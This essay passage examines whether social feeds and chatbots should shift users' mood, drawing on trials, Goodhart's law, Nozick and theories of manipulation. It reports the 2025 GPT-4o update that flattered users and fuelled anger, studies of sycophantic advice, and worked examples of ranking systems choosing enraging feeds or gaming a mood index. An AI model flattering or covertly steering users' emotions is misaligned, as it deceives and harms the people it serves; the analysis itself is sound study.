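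Earlier trials of giving up social media for at least a week found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. Their results ranged from 0.02 SD, in a study of 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in a study of 140. Small studies often give extreme results in either direction, so the newer and much larger trial deserves more weight.

Participants who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but moved about three-quarters of that time to other apps, and those who left Instagram moved all the time they freed up. The trial therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time.

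The election is a useful comparison for the night of the verdict. People in the control groups felt about 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before it or a month later. Leaving Facebook or Instagram offset roughly half of that drop or more. But a feed that a company designed to calm or enrage people might have a larger effect than having no feed.

### Why switching an algorithm off may change little

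The same partnership between Meta and outside academics also tested milder changes to feeds in 2020. Separate experiments gave people a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected polarization or other political attitudes. The studies were mainly about politics, so they are only indirect evidence about mood, but they count against the idea that any large change to a feed will quickly change its users.

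*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for these results. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by about 0.12 standard deviations, but switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no measurable effect.

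The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists. People still follow those accounts after they switch the algorithm off, which preserves much of its influence. There may be other explanations, since people who choose a chronological feed may react differently. But if the first explanation is right, an experiment that switches an algorithm off will underestimate its effect over the years.

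Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or well-being. The well-being result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 1,200 people began on the chronological feed. Their results are compatible with the algorithm lowering well-being by as much as 0.10 SD, a larger effect than Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook. Another limitation is that the survey asked about life satisfaction, which usually changes more slowly than mood.

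If a feed made people angrier by introducing them to angry accounts, reordering it for one night would leave most of the cause in place. People might be calmer that evening but just as easy to anger at the next verdict.

### Chatbots as a second channel

A chatbot can affect mood more directly than a feed because it replies to what each person says. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or topics of their choice.

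At the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used the chatbot, so it is unclear whether it caused either change. People who used it more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have had more reason to. The randomly assigned conditions are better evidence of cause, and their effects were mostly small. For example, voice seemed to reduce loneliness more than text did, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

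A team led by Hannah Rose Kirk at the UK's AI Security Institute ran a larger set of experiments, also published in 2025, that varied how strongly a chatbot sought companionship with 3,532 people. People enjoyed the friendlier versions at first, but over four weeks their enjoyment declined while signs of attachment grew. A month of regular use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health, just as hostile posts on X had an immediate effect on feelings but no lasting effect on well-being.

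Therapy chatbots have produced much larger effects. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Symptoms among users with depression fell by about half on average, an improvement of more than 0.8 SD compared with people on the waiting list. These users were unwell and wanted help, and staff monitored the conversations. People on a waiting list also know that they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look more effective than it is. The result can't be applied to 100 million people who are angry about a court case, but it shows that software can help a willing person by more than the small average effects in feed trials.

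Chatbots can also make anger worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and acknowledged that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update changed the tone of a vast number of conversations within days, though OpenAI had not set out to alter anyone's mood. No one has published a measurement of how users felt as a result.

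In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied 1,604 people who read or received a chatbot's advice about a personal conflict. Those who got flattering advice became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the advice more highly, so a company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings may reward it for keeping people angry.

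A chatbot may also calm people by correcting a false belief. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. They didn't measure anger, but someone who is furious about a remark the judge never made may well calm down on learning the truth, and the effect might last longer than the effect of reordering a feed.

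### What 0.02 SD does to 100 million people

Kramer and colleagues argued that their tiny effects mattered because Facebook was so large. They calculated that even an effect of 0.001 SD would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. One can make a similar calculation for people on the invented platform.

In the earlier example, anger scores among 100 million users were assumed to follow a bell curve with an average of 30 and an SD of 20, so about 2.28 million users score above 70 and count as "very angry". If everyone becomes 0.4 points (0.02 SD) less angry, the threshold moves from 2 to 2.02 SD above the average, and about 106,000 people no longer count as very angry.

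On the night of the verdict, the same shift would take more people out of the very angry group. With the average at 44, the threshold is only 1.3 SD away, and about 9.7 million users are very angry. Lowering everyone's anger by 0.02 SD would take about 340,000 people out of the group. That is under 4% of those who are very angry, and the verdict itself would have added more than 7 million.

These figures depend on assumptions that are partly false. A bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 20 gives about 6.7 million users an anger score below zero, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. Real scores would probably cluster near the bottom, with fewer and fewer users towards the top, so the number near the threshold could be quite different.

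The calculation also assumes that everyone's anger changes by the same amount. An average fall of 0.4 points could instead mean that 10 million people became 4 points less angry and the other 90 million didn't change. If those 10 million were the calmest users, nobody would leave the very angry group. If they were the angriest, about 885,000 people would leave it on an ordinary day. A trial that reports only an average effect doesn't show which of these happened.

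In the original example, the people who cross the line hardly change. Someone whose score falls from 70.2 to 69.8 is no longer "very angry", but neither they nor their family would notice a difference. The 106,000 figure matters a great deal if people start doing something at 70, such as throwing stones. But if the risk rises gradually with anger, the figure depends mostly on where the platform drew the line.

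### When everyone's feed changes at once

Nearly all these trials changed the feeds of a small number of people while their friends' feeds stayed the same. A platform that reordered every feed would also change what those friends wrote, and their posts would affect everyone else. Researchers call these network effects.

Suppose a new feed directly lowers each user's anger by 0.4 points, and everyone's anger also moves by half of the average change across the platform. A small trial would measure a fall of 0.4 points, because the platform's average would barely change. If everyone got the new feed, anger would fall by a total of 0.8 points, by the same calculation as in the earlier example of spreading calm. If people's anger moved by only a tenth of the average change, the total fall would be about 0.44 points. The rain study suggests that emotional expression spreads strongly between friends,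 but no study has established whether the total for anger would be closer to 0.8 or 0.44.

People may also change what they write. Stray and colleagues expect journalists and politicians to post more constructively if platforms reward them for it, which would make the effect on polarization larger than in their trial. Writers do adapt to ranking systems, as Facebook found with "meaningful social interactions", but often in ways the designers don't want. Angry writers might learn to phrase their posts so that a classifier mistakes them for compassionate ones.

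Facebook's arrival at American colleges, one after another in 2004 and 2005, provides some evidence of what happens when whole communities change at once. Economists compared students' mental health before and after it arrived. Allcott and colleagues put the estimated harm at 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the benefit they found from leaving Facebook. This estimate includes any effect students had on one another, and it doesn't suggest that network effects are enormous. But Facebook then had no news feed, and college students aren't typical of its users today.

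The platform could get better evidence by changing every feed in some randomly chosen cities and none in others. It would still miss effects that spread between cities, and it would need to survey people as well as measure what they write.

### Choosing whom to influence

A company could use its estimates of individual mood to pick out the people it expects to influence most. None of the feed trials tested this, but they suggest that some groups respond more than others. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, nearly three times the average effect. The benefit of leaving Facebook was larger among people aged 35 and over.

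Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The difference between young women and other Instagram users wasn't quite statistically significant.

The most obvious people to target are those who already feel bad. An earlier, smaller Facebook trial found that leaving helped them most, but in the 2020 study people who started out feeling worse didn't benefit significantly more than the rest. The case for targeting is stronger with chatbots, because Therabot's large effects were found in people with symptoms. OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations also found that a small share of users accounted for much of the emotional use. An update could therefore leave the average user's mood unchanged and still have a large effect on the people who rely on the chatbot for comfort.

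## What a system that can move mood should aim at

Engineers have to choose what a feed or chatbot will maximise, and average mood is only one option. Whatever measure they choose has to produce good results even when a strong optimiser searches a huge range of possible feeds or replies for the one that scores best. Such a search tends to find cases where the score is high but the result is bad.

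### Engagement and regret

Engagement covers the clicks, comments, shares and minutes that a feed produces. It is easy to count and records real choices, and people can't benefit from a feed they don't open. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings benefited consumers much more than showing everyone the bestsellers, though some consumers gained far more than others.

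*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out that clicks and views mostly record quick, emotional reactions. If someone opens an app 20 times a day and thinks once a week about what they want from it, the system gets 140 quick reactions a week and probably never sees the one considered judgement. A strong optimiser would learn what makes this person react, which after a divisive verdict is likely to be a furious post.

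*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection gets lost inside a company, where the recommender records engagement, managers count daily active users and investors look at quarterly revenue.

Some researchers would instead aim for choices that people don't regret, which was also the goal of Elon Musk's "unregretted user-seconds". *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* treats regret as what someone loses when the option they chose turns out worse than one they passed up. If an evening on the feed was worth 3 to a user and an evening with a friend would have been worth 7, the regret is 4. A strong optimiser could reduce reported regret by improving the feed, or by keeping users from finding out what they missed.

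Adding a well-being campaign to a feed that still maximises engagement may not help. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a field experiment in which the recommender seems to have learned from users' responses to such a campaign and reversed the campaign's intended effect.

### Average mood and Goodhart's law

The platform could ask randomly chosen users how they feel at that moment and try to raise the average. Unlike engagement, this average would fall when users were miserable, even if their misery produced more comments. An optimiser could still raise it with flattery, distraction or comforting lies. If the company replaced the survey with an index built from posts, the target would be even easier to game.

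Suppose 80 of every 100 users have an anger score of 20 and the other 20 have a score of 70, so the index stands at its usual 30. The platform tests two changes. The first improves the feed and makes everyone 2 points less angry, which lowers the index to 28. The second delays angry posts by an hour. Half of the angry users stop posting, and all 20 become 5 points angrier. The index now averages only the users who still post, 80 at 20 and 10 at 75, so it falls to about 26, although the average for all 100 users has risen to 31. A system rewarded for lowering the index would choose the second change.

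This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone optimises it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the relationship as G = M + ξ, where G is the goal, M the measure and ξ the gap between them. If calm is 100 minus anger, M and G both started at 70. After the second change, M is about 74, G is 69 and the gap is about −5. Pushing M higher may keep improving G or stop improving it. In the "strong" form of the law, it drives G to its minimum.

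The strong form is likely when extreme readings usually come from errors. If a very low anger index is more often due to missing users than to real calm, a search for the lowest index will mostly find ways to lose users. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that when a measure omits something important, an optimiser may sacrifice much of it for a tiny gain in the score. Because nobody can tell beforehand when further optimisation will start to do harm, the paper recommends limiting how hard a system optimises. The platform could stop adjusting the feed once the index improves by a point, then survey everyone, including users who no longer post.

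### The experience machine

Even a perfect measure of mood might be the wrong target. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Users float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and believe the experience is real. If only feelings mattered, people would have every reason to plug in for life.

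Nozick thinks we would refuse, for three reasons. We want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them, we want to be a certain sort of person, and we want contact with a reality that people didn't make. In 1989 he added that we want our important emotions to fit the facts.

A platform that maximised average mood would be building a weak version of Nozick's experience machine. On the night of the verdict, it might hide all mention of the ruling and give 100 million people a pleasant evening. Nozick finds a machine that gives everyone the same illusion less objectionable than a solitary one, but still objectionable. However, he accepts that a short visit might be harmless or even useful, so his argument counts much more against a lifetime of soothing feeds than against one soothing evening.

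Hedonists, who believe that pleasure is the only thing good for us in itself, reply that people refuse the machine for irrelevant reasons. They may doubt that it would work, worry about their families or simply prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard restates this reply in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). He had earlier asked people to imagine they were already in a machine and could leave. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) reports that 87% preferred to stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if they were really a millionaire in Monaco.

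Another philosopher, Dan Weijers, found that only 16% of 79 people would plug into Nozick's original machine. Weijers then asked 82 others about a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of these, 54.5% thought Boris should choose the machine. Rowland objected that Boris would be far happier in the machine, so people could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighed it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

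The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that a real life and an equally pleasant simulated one were equally good. Rowland did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. But even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose the real life, because they would give up no pleasure and reality might turn out to matter. The result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but we can't tell from it how much.

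The most relevant experiment for a feed is in Hindriks and Douven's *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), which offered people a pill as well as the machine. The machine replaces what people perceive, while the pill only makes them feel better about it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% chose pleasure when it came from the machine and 53% when it came from the pill. People seem to care less about having appropriate feelings than about living in the real world. A feed that reports the verdict in a gentler tone is like the pill, and a feed that hides it is more like the machine. What most people choose doesn't prove what is good for them, but a platform that claims to serve its users should consider it.

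### Life satisfaction

*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, suggests measuring it with the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire that also covers relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate a model, and would train it on the answers only if they proved valid.

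A judgement of one's whole life can include things that an average of moods leaves out. Nozick points out that most of us would rather have a life that gets happier than one that gets less happy, even if the total happiness is the same. Moods of 3, 5 and 7 in three successive decades have the same average as moods of 7, 5 and 3, though a person living through them could tell the difference.

However, people can become satisfied by expecting less. A strong optimiser with years to work might discourage ambitions that were likely to fail and keep people from seeing others who were doing better than them. Life satisfaction also changes too slowly for the system to learn much from the night of the verdict, even if it ended in a riot.

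### Earlier wishes or later ones

The platform could avoid choosing a theory of the good life by asking users what they want when they stop to think, but their answers will depend on how it words the question. *Constructive Alignment* cites a well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. A company that wanted permission to calm its users could ask whether they would like to see less rage, and it would get a different answer if it asked whether they would like to see fewer people objecting to the ruling.

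A more serious problem is that the feed may change what people want. Suppose a user wants detailed news about the courts, but loses interest after a year of soothing posts and is delighted with the feed. It isn't obvious whether to judge the platform by the user's earlier wishes or the later ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight answers and find that each one either encourages objectionable influence in some case or lets the system do very little.

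In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he values the first at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each later one at +100. If we judge each step by Bob's wishes at the time, three steps are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and the system should convert him. If we judge every step by his final wishes, even the first is worth +100, so the system has even more reason to convert him.

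Judging by Bob's earliest wishes protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the system learns his wishes, the system will try to keep him believing them and win him back if he has doubts. Acting on early wishes can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

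We could instead use the wishes people would have developed without the system. This allows for ordinary growth, but the system could never help people improve their wishes beyond what they would have managed alone, and it would still make Derek a poet. A stricter rule forbids the system from changing how people's wishes develop, but in most of the examples this leaves the system with nothing to do. A system that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone because the first conspiracy theory has a value of −100, but it would show people clickbait, since they enjoy it at first and lose trust in the feed only later.

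Designers could also serve the wishes they consider correct, such as those Bob would have if he were well informed. They would then have to defend that choice, and Derek's case shows that serving the "correct" wishes can turn someone into a person who no longer has them.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which permits a policy only if every version of the person, earlier or later, would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. If several policies pass, the system must not choose one when another would be better for some version and worse for none. This rules out converting Bob, but it often permits nothing except inaction, an objection that *Constructive Alignment* also raises. It is also unclear what inaction would be for a feed.

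It may help to ask why a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Later choices may deserve more weight if they reflect a well-formed view, and less if the person has stopped considering all the information. The user who gave up on court news may have read enough to trust the judges, or the feed may have stopped mentioning the judges. This seems to me the right way to tell the two cases apart, but the company would be judging the effects of its own feed.

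### Emotions that fit the facts

A target based on fitting emotions, such as the apt anger that Srinivasan defends, would not reward illusions. To measure it, the platform would need to know what happened in court, which reporters can establish, and what each user believes happened and how angry they are, which surveys can cover. It would also need to know how much anger the ruling deserves, and there is no agreed scale for that. A more modest target would be to reduce false beliefs about the ruling.

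A system that optimised strongly for emotions that fit their objects could do great damage, even if it measured fit perfectly. The world contains enough real injustice to keep anyone justifiably furious all day, and a feed that showed nothing else would score very well. Whether an emotion fits its object doesn't settle how much time to spend on that object. Nozick ends with a broader ideal, a life to which happiness is a fitting response, and a feed can do only a little to provide it.

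### A goal the public chooses

A parliament or a citizens' assembly could choose the target and how to measure it, which would give the target a legitimacy that a company's engineers can't give it. Either body might decide, for example, to reduce polarization even if users had slightly worse experiences as a result.

But people tend to choose among goals that someone has already put into words. Edelman and colleagues give the example of education, where political debate centres on raising test scores while a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens goes unspoken. An assembly might ask for a lower anger index mainly because the index exists. If the system were also scored on public approval, a strong optimiser could learn to influence the people who choose the next target.

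### Targets richer than preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that designers shouldn't treat preferences as the basic standard for AI. Several newer proposals offer alternatives. Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking of preferences records what people choose but not why. Someone who puts work before family has the same ranking whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent people's reasons and separate lasting values from habits, addictions and fads. Such a model should distinguish a wish for connection from compulsive scrolling, but they acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical.

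*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It draws on four kinds of theory, which locate the good life in pleasure, in getting what one wants, in goods such as friendship and knowledge, or in excellence of character. The paper doesn't choose among the theories, because these elements can reinforce one another. But they might conflict after the verdict. A user might feel best ignoring the ruling, want to argue about it all night, and show the most courage by joining a protest. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users and communities decide what to pursue, since a company that decided for them would be paternalistic. That is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of wishes that the system itself has shaped.

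*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) includes a scoring sheet for chatbots' answers. An answer earns 3 points for referring to principles of flourishing, 2 for exceptional compassion and 1 for considering long-term effects, and it loses 100 for promoting harmful behaviour. A model trained to maximise this score might learn to talk about flourishing at every opportunity.

*Constructive Alignment* combines a target with limits. The system tries to raise its estimate of a person's well-being, but it must also preserve "inner coherence" between their immediate urges, practical goals, identity and values. If D is the amount of conflict between these at each step, the rule is

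D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

where ε is the most conflict allowed and γ, which is at most 1, can give later conflict less weight. A feed that encouraged someone to scroll all night when they valued being awake for their children would use up this allowance. But an optimiser could also reduce the conflict by weakening the person's values until they matched the urges.

A second limit, "reflective endorsement", requires that people don't end up too dissatisfied with how things went. This limit alone would permit Bob's conversion, because he doesn't regret it once he is a conspiracy theorist. The proposal therefore relies heavily on its separate caps on how far preferences may drift.

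### A hundred people and three policies

Whatever the platform measures, it has to decide how to combine the results for different people. Suppose it can choose among three policies for 100 people, ten of whom are much unhappier than the rest. Policy A raises the mood of the other 90 by 2 points and lowers the mood of the unhappiest ten by 10. Policy B changes nothing. Policy C raises the mood of the unhappiest ten by 5 points and doesn't affect the rest. The average change is (90 × 2 − 10 × 10) / 100 = +0.8 for A, zero for B and (10 × 5) / 100 = +0.5 for C.

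| Target | Policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Unclear, perhaps A | Ten people in distress may post and comment more |
| Average momentary mood | A | It has the highest average |
| Mood, with extra weight for the unhappiest | C | It helps the people whose gains count most |
| Life satisfaction | Unclear | A change in mood may not alter how people judge their lives |
| What users want on reflection | Unclear | Some of the 90 might refuse to gain at the others' expense |
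| Emotions that fit the facts | Unclear | It depends on why people feel as they do |
| A goal chosen by majority vote | A, if people vote for their own mood | Ninety people do best under A |
| Only a limit on harm, such as "lower nobody by more than 5 points" | B or C | The limit excludes A but doesn't choose between the others |

Under Layard's formula, which adds up h^α/α for everyone, a little extra weight on unhappy people is enough to reject A. Suppose the 90 start at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the unhappiest ten start at 20. With a mild α of 0.5, A changes the total by −3.1 and C by +10.6. If A instead took 10 points from ten of the contented people and gave everyone else 2, it would change the total by +11.4 and narrowly beat C. Both versions of A raise the average by 0.8, so a platform that knew only the average couldn't tell them apart.

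### Something to maximise or a limit to respect

Nozick's experience machine is an objection to treating pleasure as the only good. He also objected to the idea that we should always maximise the good. The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) quotes his description of rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do". Course notes from Pomona College illustrate this with a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing another innocent person. A sheriff whose goal was to minimise innocent deaths would do it. A side constraint forbids the killing but lets the sheriff save the others in any permissible way.

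If harm only incurs a penalty, an optimiser can offset it with small gains to many people. Suppose the platform deducts 500 points from a new feed's score for every person it seriously harms. If the feed improves the mood of 100 million people by 0.01 of a point each, the total gain is a million points. The system would choose this improvement, which nobody could feel, even if the feed seriously harmed almost 2,000 people. A larger penalty would lower that number, but a constraint against serious harm would forbid the trade altogether.

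Constraints are also easier to agree on. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that people can usually specify what an AI must not do without first agreeing on what makes a life good. But any change to 100 million feeds will probably harm someone, so a ban on all harm would rule out every feed, including the current one. The platform would have to set an acceptable level of risk, and a strong optimiser may take as much risk as that level allows.

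Laukkonen and colleagues describe safety rules that only limit harm as a floor without a ceiling. If a system maximises engagement under such rules, and its objective has no term for mood, users will get the most engaging feed the rules allow. That feed could make millions of them slightly miserable without seriously harming anyone.

### What each position would accept

Supporters of the forecast-only view would reject any target that includes mood, even one based on whether emotions fit the circumstances, because the platform would still be deciding how people should feel. They could accept limits on acts such as threats. They should also be wary of engagement as a target, because it can reward a system for changing people's moods.

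Welfarists want something to maximise, and their best candidate is probably well-being over months or years, with extra weight for the unhappiest and a firm rule against lying. Welfarists disagree about the experience machine. Layard counts only happiness, but a welfarist who thinks contact with reality is part of a good life would refuse to hide the verdict even if nobody ever found out.

On the emergency view, the platform needs only a limit on grave harm and a duty to stay within it by the least intrusive means, not a target mood. That leaves open what the feed should do on ordinary days.

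The permission view allows as many targets as there are users. One person may choose a feed that maximises cheerfulness, and another may ask for every upsetting detail of the trial. Influenceable preferences are a particular problem for this view, because when someone renews their permission after a year of calming posts, the feed itself may have produced their wish to continue. Asking them again after a few weeks on an ordinary feed would partly solve this.

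Proponents of giving the task to government want one public target for everyone. In an accountable version, parliament would choose the target and the courts would enforce individual rights as constraints. Without those constraints, a government that maximised measured calm would have the same incentive as a company to silence the unhappiest people, and far more power to do so.

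## Where service becomes manipulation

A platform can pursue a good goal by bad means. Suppose a user is furious because they believe a judge took a bribe, and the platform knows this is false. It could show the user the evidence, or it could fill their feed with puppies until the anger passed. Both might calm the user equally well, but many people would call only the second manipulation, and philosophers disagree about why.

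### What philosophers mean by manipulation

One influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *Online Manipulation* (2019), also by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, opens with a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". Facebook denied offering this, but the report shows why a manipulator would want a mood index, which can reveal when people are easiest to influence.

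Manipulation can be open, though secrecy matters because people can't resist an influence they don't notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives examples. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parent knows what the teenager is doing and why, yet most people count nagging as manipulation, along with guilt trips and peer pressure. A chatbot would also be manipulating a user openly if it kept telling them how disappointed their friends would be to see them join a protest.

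In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous without cause.

On Noggle's account, a feed manipulates people if it soothes warranted anger, but may not if it soothes anger at a false rumour. Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether anger is warranted. If only the influencer's standards matter, platform operators who sincerely believe anger is always a mistake can't manipulate anyone by calming them.

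Nagging is a problem for this account too. A parent who buys the phone to get a quiet evening may have no false beliefs or unsuitable feelings. In 2025 Noggle replied that people who give in to pressure do make a mistake, because they act against their better judgement. That is true of some parents, but others may reasonably decide that the quiet is worth the money.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk focuses on the manipulator instead of the victim. He argues that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. They use whatever works, whether or not it is a good argument. This description fits a ranking system rewarded for comments, since the system will promote a lie as readily as the truth if both draw the same number of comments. Klenk's account also explains how someone can manipulate people without intending to.

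But Klenk's account seems too broad. A dentist who plays soft music in the waiting room chooses it because it calms patients, not because it gives them a reason to be calm, and few people would call that manipulation. This matters especially for mood, because many things that cheer people up, such as music and sunshine, do so without giving them reasons.

Some philosophers have given up on a single definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether that feature is wrong. If a platform secretly demoted posts, someone could then object to the secrecy without proving that anyone's beliefs got worse.

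Manipulation may also be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most people would accept this, but many would add that the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work. For a similar reason, supporters of the emergency view ask for the least intrusive measure.

### Four questions about an AI system

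Software can influence people in ways its makers never planned. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) therefore ask whether a system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly and whether it harms them.

A system has an incentive to change people's mood if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers look for this incentive by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to everything they affect, then checking whether any path from the actions to the reward passes through mood.

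Suppose a platform rewards its ranking system for comments, and the number a user writes in an evening equals their interest in the posts plus a tenth of their anger score. A calm feed scores 2 for interest and leaves anger at 30, so the user writes 2 + 3 = 5 comments. An enraging feed scores only 1.5 for interest but raises anger to 44, so the user writes 1.5 + 4.4 = 5.9. The system chooses the enraging feed because it makes the user angrier. Designers can remove this incentive by making the system calculate as though anger will stay at 30 whatever it shows. The enraging feed then scores 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, so the system chooses the calm feed, which still scores 5.

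A system may have an incentive and never act on it, for example because it has too little data. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. We can test for it by changing the situation and seeing whether the system adapts. If court news stops making a user angry and the system switches to immigration news that does, the anger is probably not a side effect.

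Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues regard influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. A nagged parent fits neither category well, since they know what is happening and dislike it but can still say no. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that can backfire.

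Judging harm means comparing what happened to people with what would have happened otherwise, which raises the familiar problem of choosing a neutral feed. Some researchers avoid this problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it is harmful. But under that definition, software that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn would be manipulative, even if the pupils asked for it.

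In the verdict example, intent is the easiest of the four to settle. If the company's staff reorder the feed on the eve of the verdict to lower the index, they clearly intend to change people's mood, whether or not the software itself can intend anything.

### Would it survive being announced?

In 1795 Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein similarly argued that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens.

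The test can mean that people would accept the measure if they knew about it, or that it would still work if they knew. A surprise party passes the first version but not the second. Many default settings pass the second. In a 2015 study led by the economist George Loewenstein, people filling in forms about end-of-life care were still influenced by the default option after researchers told them about it. A platform could probably announce that it was showing fewer furious posts that night, explain how to switch this off, and keep most of the effect. If it announced that it had told its chatbots to cheer everyone up, users would be suspicious of anything kind the chatbots said.

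Kant saw that passing the publicity test doesn't make an action right, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide. China's internet regulator, for example, announced its campaign against gloomy posts. The test is therefore more useful where people can refuse or reverse an action once they hear about it.

A company may also be wrong about what its users would accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking them, for example, how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it. That approval is weaker evidence if the feed helped to produce it, as it did for Bob and the conspiracy theories.

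### When nobody in particular is the target

The platform might reply that it isn't manipulating anyone because it only wants to change an average. It could add that it hasn't singled out any user or exploited anyone's particular weakness, and that no user would notice becoming 0.4 points less angry.

But an average can't change unless at least some people do. Suppose each of the platform's 100 million users has a 1% chance of joining a protest about the verdict, and the calmer feed lowers that chance to 0.98%. About 20,000 people who would have gone then stay at home. Neither the platform nor the people themselves can tell who was affected.

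Using only totals protects privacy, but it doesn't address the worry that researchers will change people's minds. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes an experiment with vaccination adverts in six countries. The researchers didn't ask for consent, and an ethics board at the University of Texas at Austin approved this because the researchers saw only aggregate figures.

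The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each add an imperceptible amount of pain to each of a thousand victims, who end up in agony. Most people think the torturers act wrongly, but it is hard to say what any one of them did wrong, because none made any victim noticeably worse off. The platform's case is simpler because one company makes all the small changes and wants the total effect.

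We already treat air pollution this way. A factory's smoke can shorten lives in a city even if nobody can name a victim, and governments limit the smoke anyway.

Shifting the public's average mood is less cruel than targeting a grieving person at their weakest moment, but it is harder to notice, so people have less chance to resist it or complain.

### Did Facebook's users consent?

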